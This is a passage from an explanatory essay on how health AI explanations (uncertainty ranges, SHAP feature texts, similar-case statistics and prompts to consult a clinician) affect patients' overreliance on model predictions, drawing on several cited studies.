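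This doesn't mean that hospitals should hide uncertainty. The probabilities described which drug was best, whereas a risk model could give a range, such as 20% to 40%, or show how often similar predictions have been wrong. But a range may not help if the text after it gives fluent reasons for the number in the middle. That text would also have to explain the uncertainty, for example by saying that the model has overestimated risk for people like this patient.

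Khanna and colleagues propose withholding explanations when the AI isn't confident. In their simulation, this produced more benefit than always explaining. But patients would get no reasons for the most doubtful predictions, and withholding them could conflict with a legal right to an explanation.

### Explanations that expose mistakes

Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI if they make its errors easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that the more obvious an explanation made the AI's mistake, the less people followed the AI's advice. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better at both accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

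A SHAP text makes it easy for patients to spot wrong inputs, such as "You smoke" for someone who has never smoked. But they can't tell whether 7 points is too much for smoking, or whether 30% of people with a 30% prediction actually get the disease.

Similar cases could help with that last question. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), examples helped people make correct decisions in situations where feature-based explanations rarely did. Participants could see when the AI had been wrong about the examples, and most became eager to discredit its prediction. In the skin study, the similar pictures always had the diagnosis the AI predicted, so they could only support its prediction. For the older smoker, a useful version would be "Of 100 similar people in our records, 15 had the disease," which would show that 30% might be too high.

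### Taking questions to a clinician

In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department at Columbia, DBMI, Xu argues that health AI should prepare patients to talk with a doctor, bringing what they have noticed, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask rather than a diagnosis. The older smoker's explanation could end with "How often is this prediction wrong for people like me?" and "Would you still recommend the drug if my risk were 15%?"

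This is sensible, because a clinician can examine the patient and consider facts the model doesn't use. But the skin study didn't test it, and it works only if patients still have doubts. As the Columbia article points out, a doctor may first have to talk a patient out of a wrong answer. Emotionally adapted wording could also make inaccurate advice harder to reject, as Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept in *Authors’ Reply*, though their study didn't measure this.

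Clinicians may be influenced too. If a patient opens the appointment by reading out the AI's explanation, the doctor hears the AI's answer before forming an independent opinion. The patient could describe the symptoms first and show the prediction afterwards, which would take no extra time or money.
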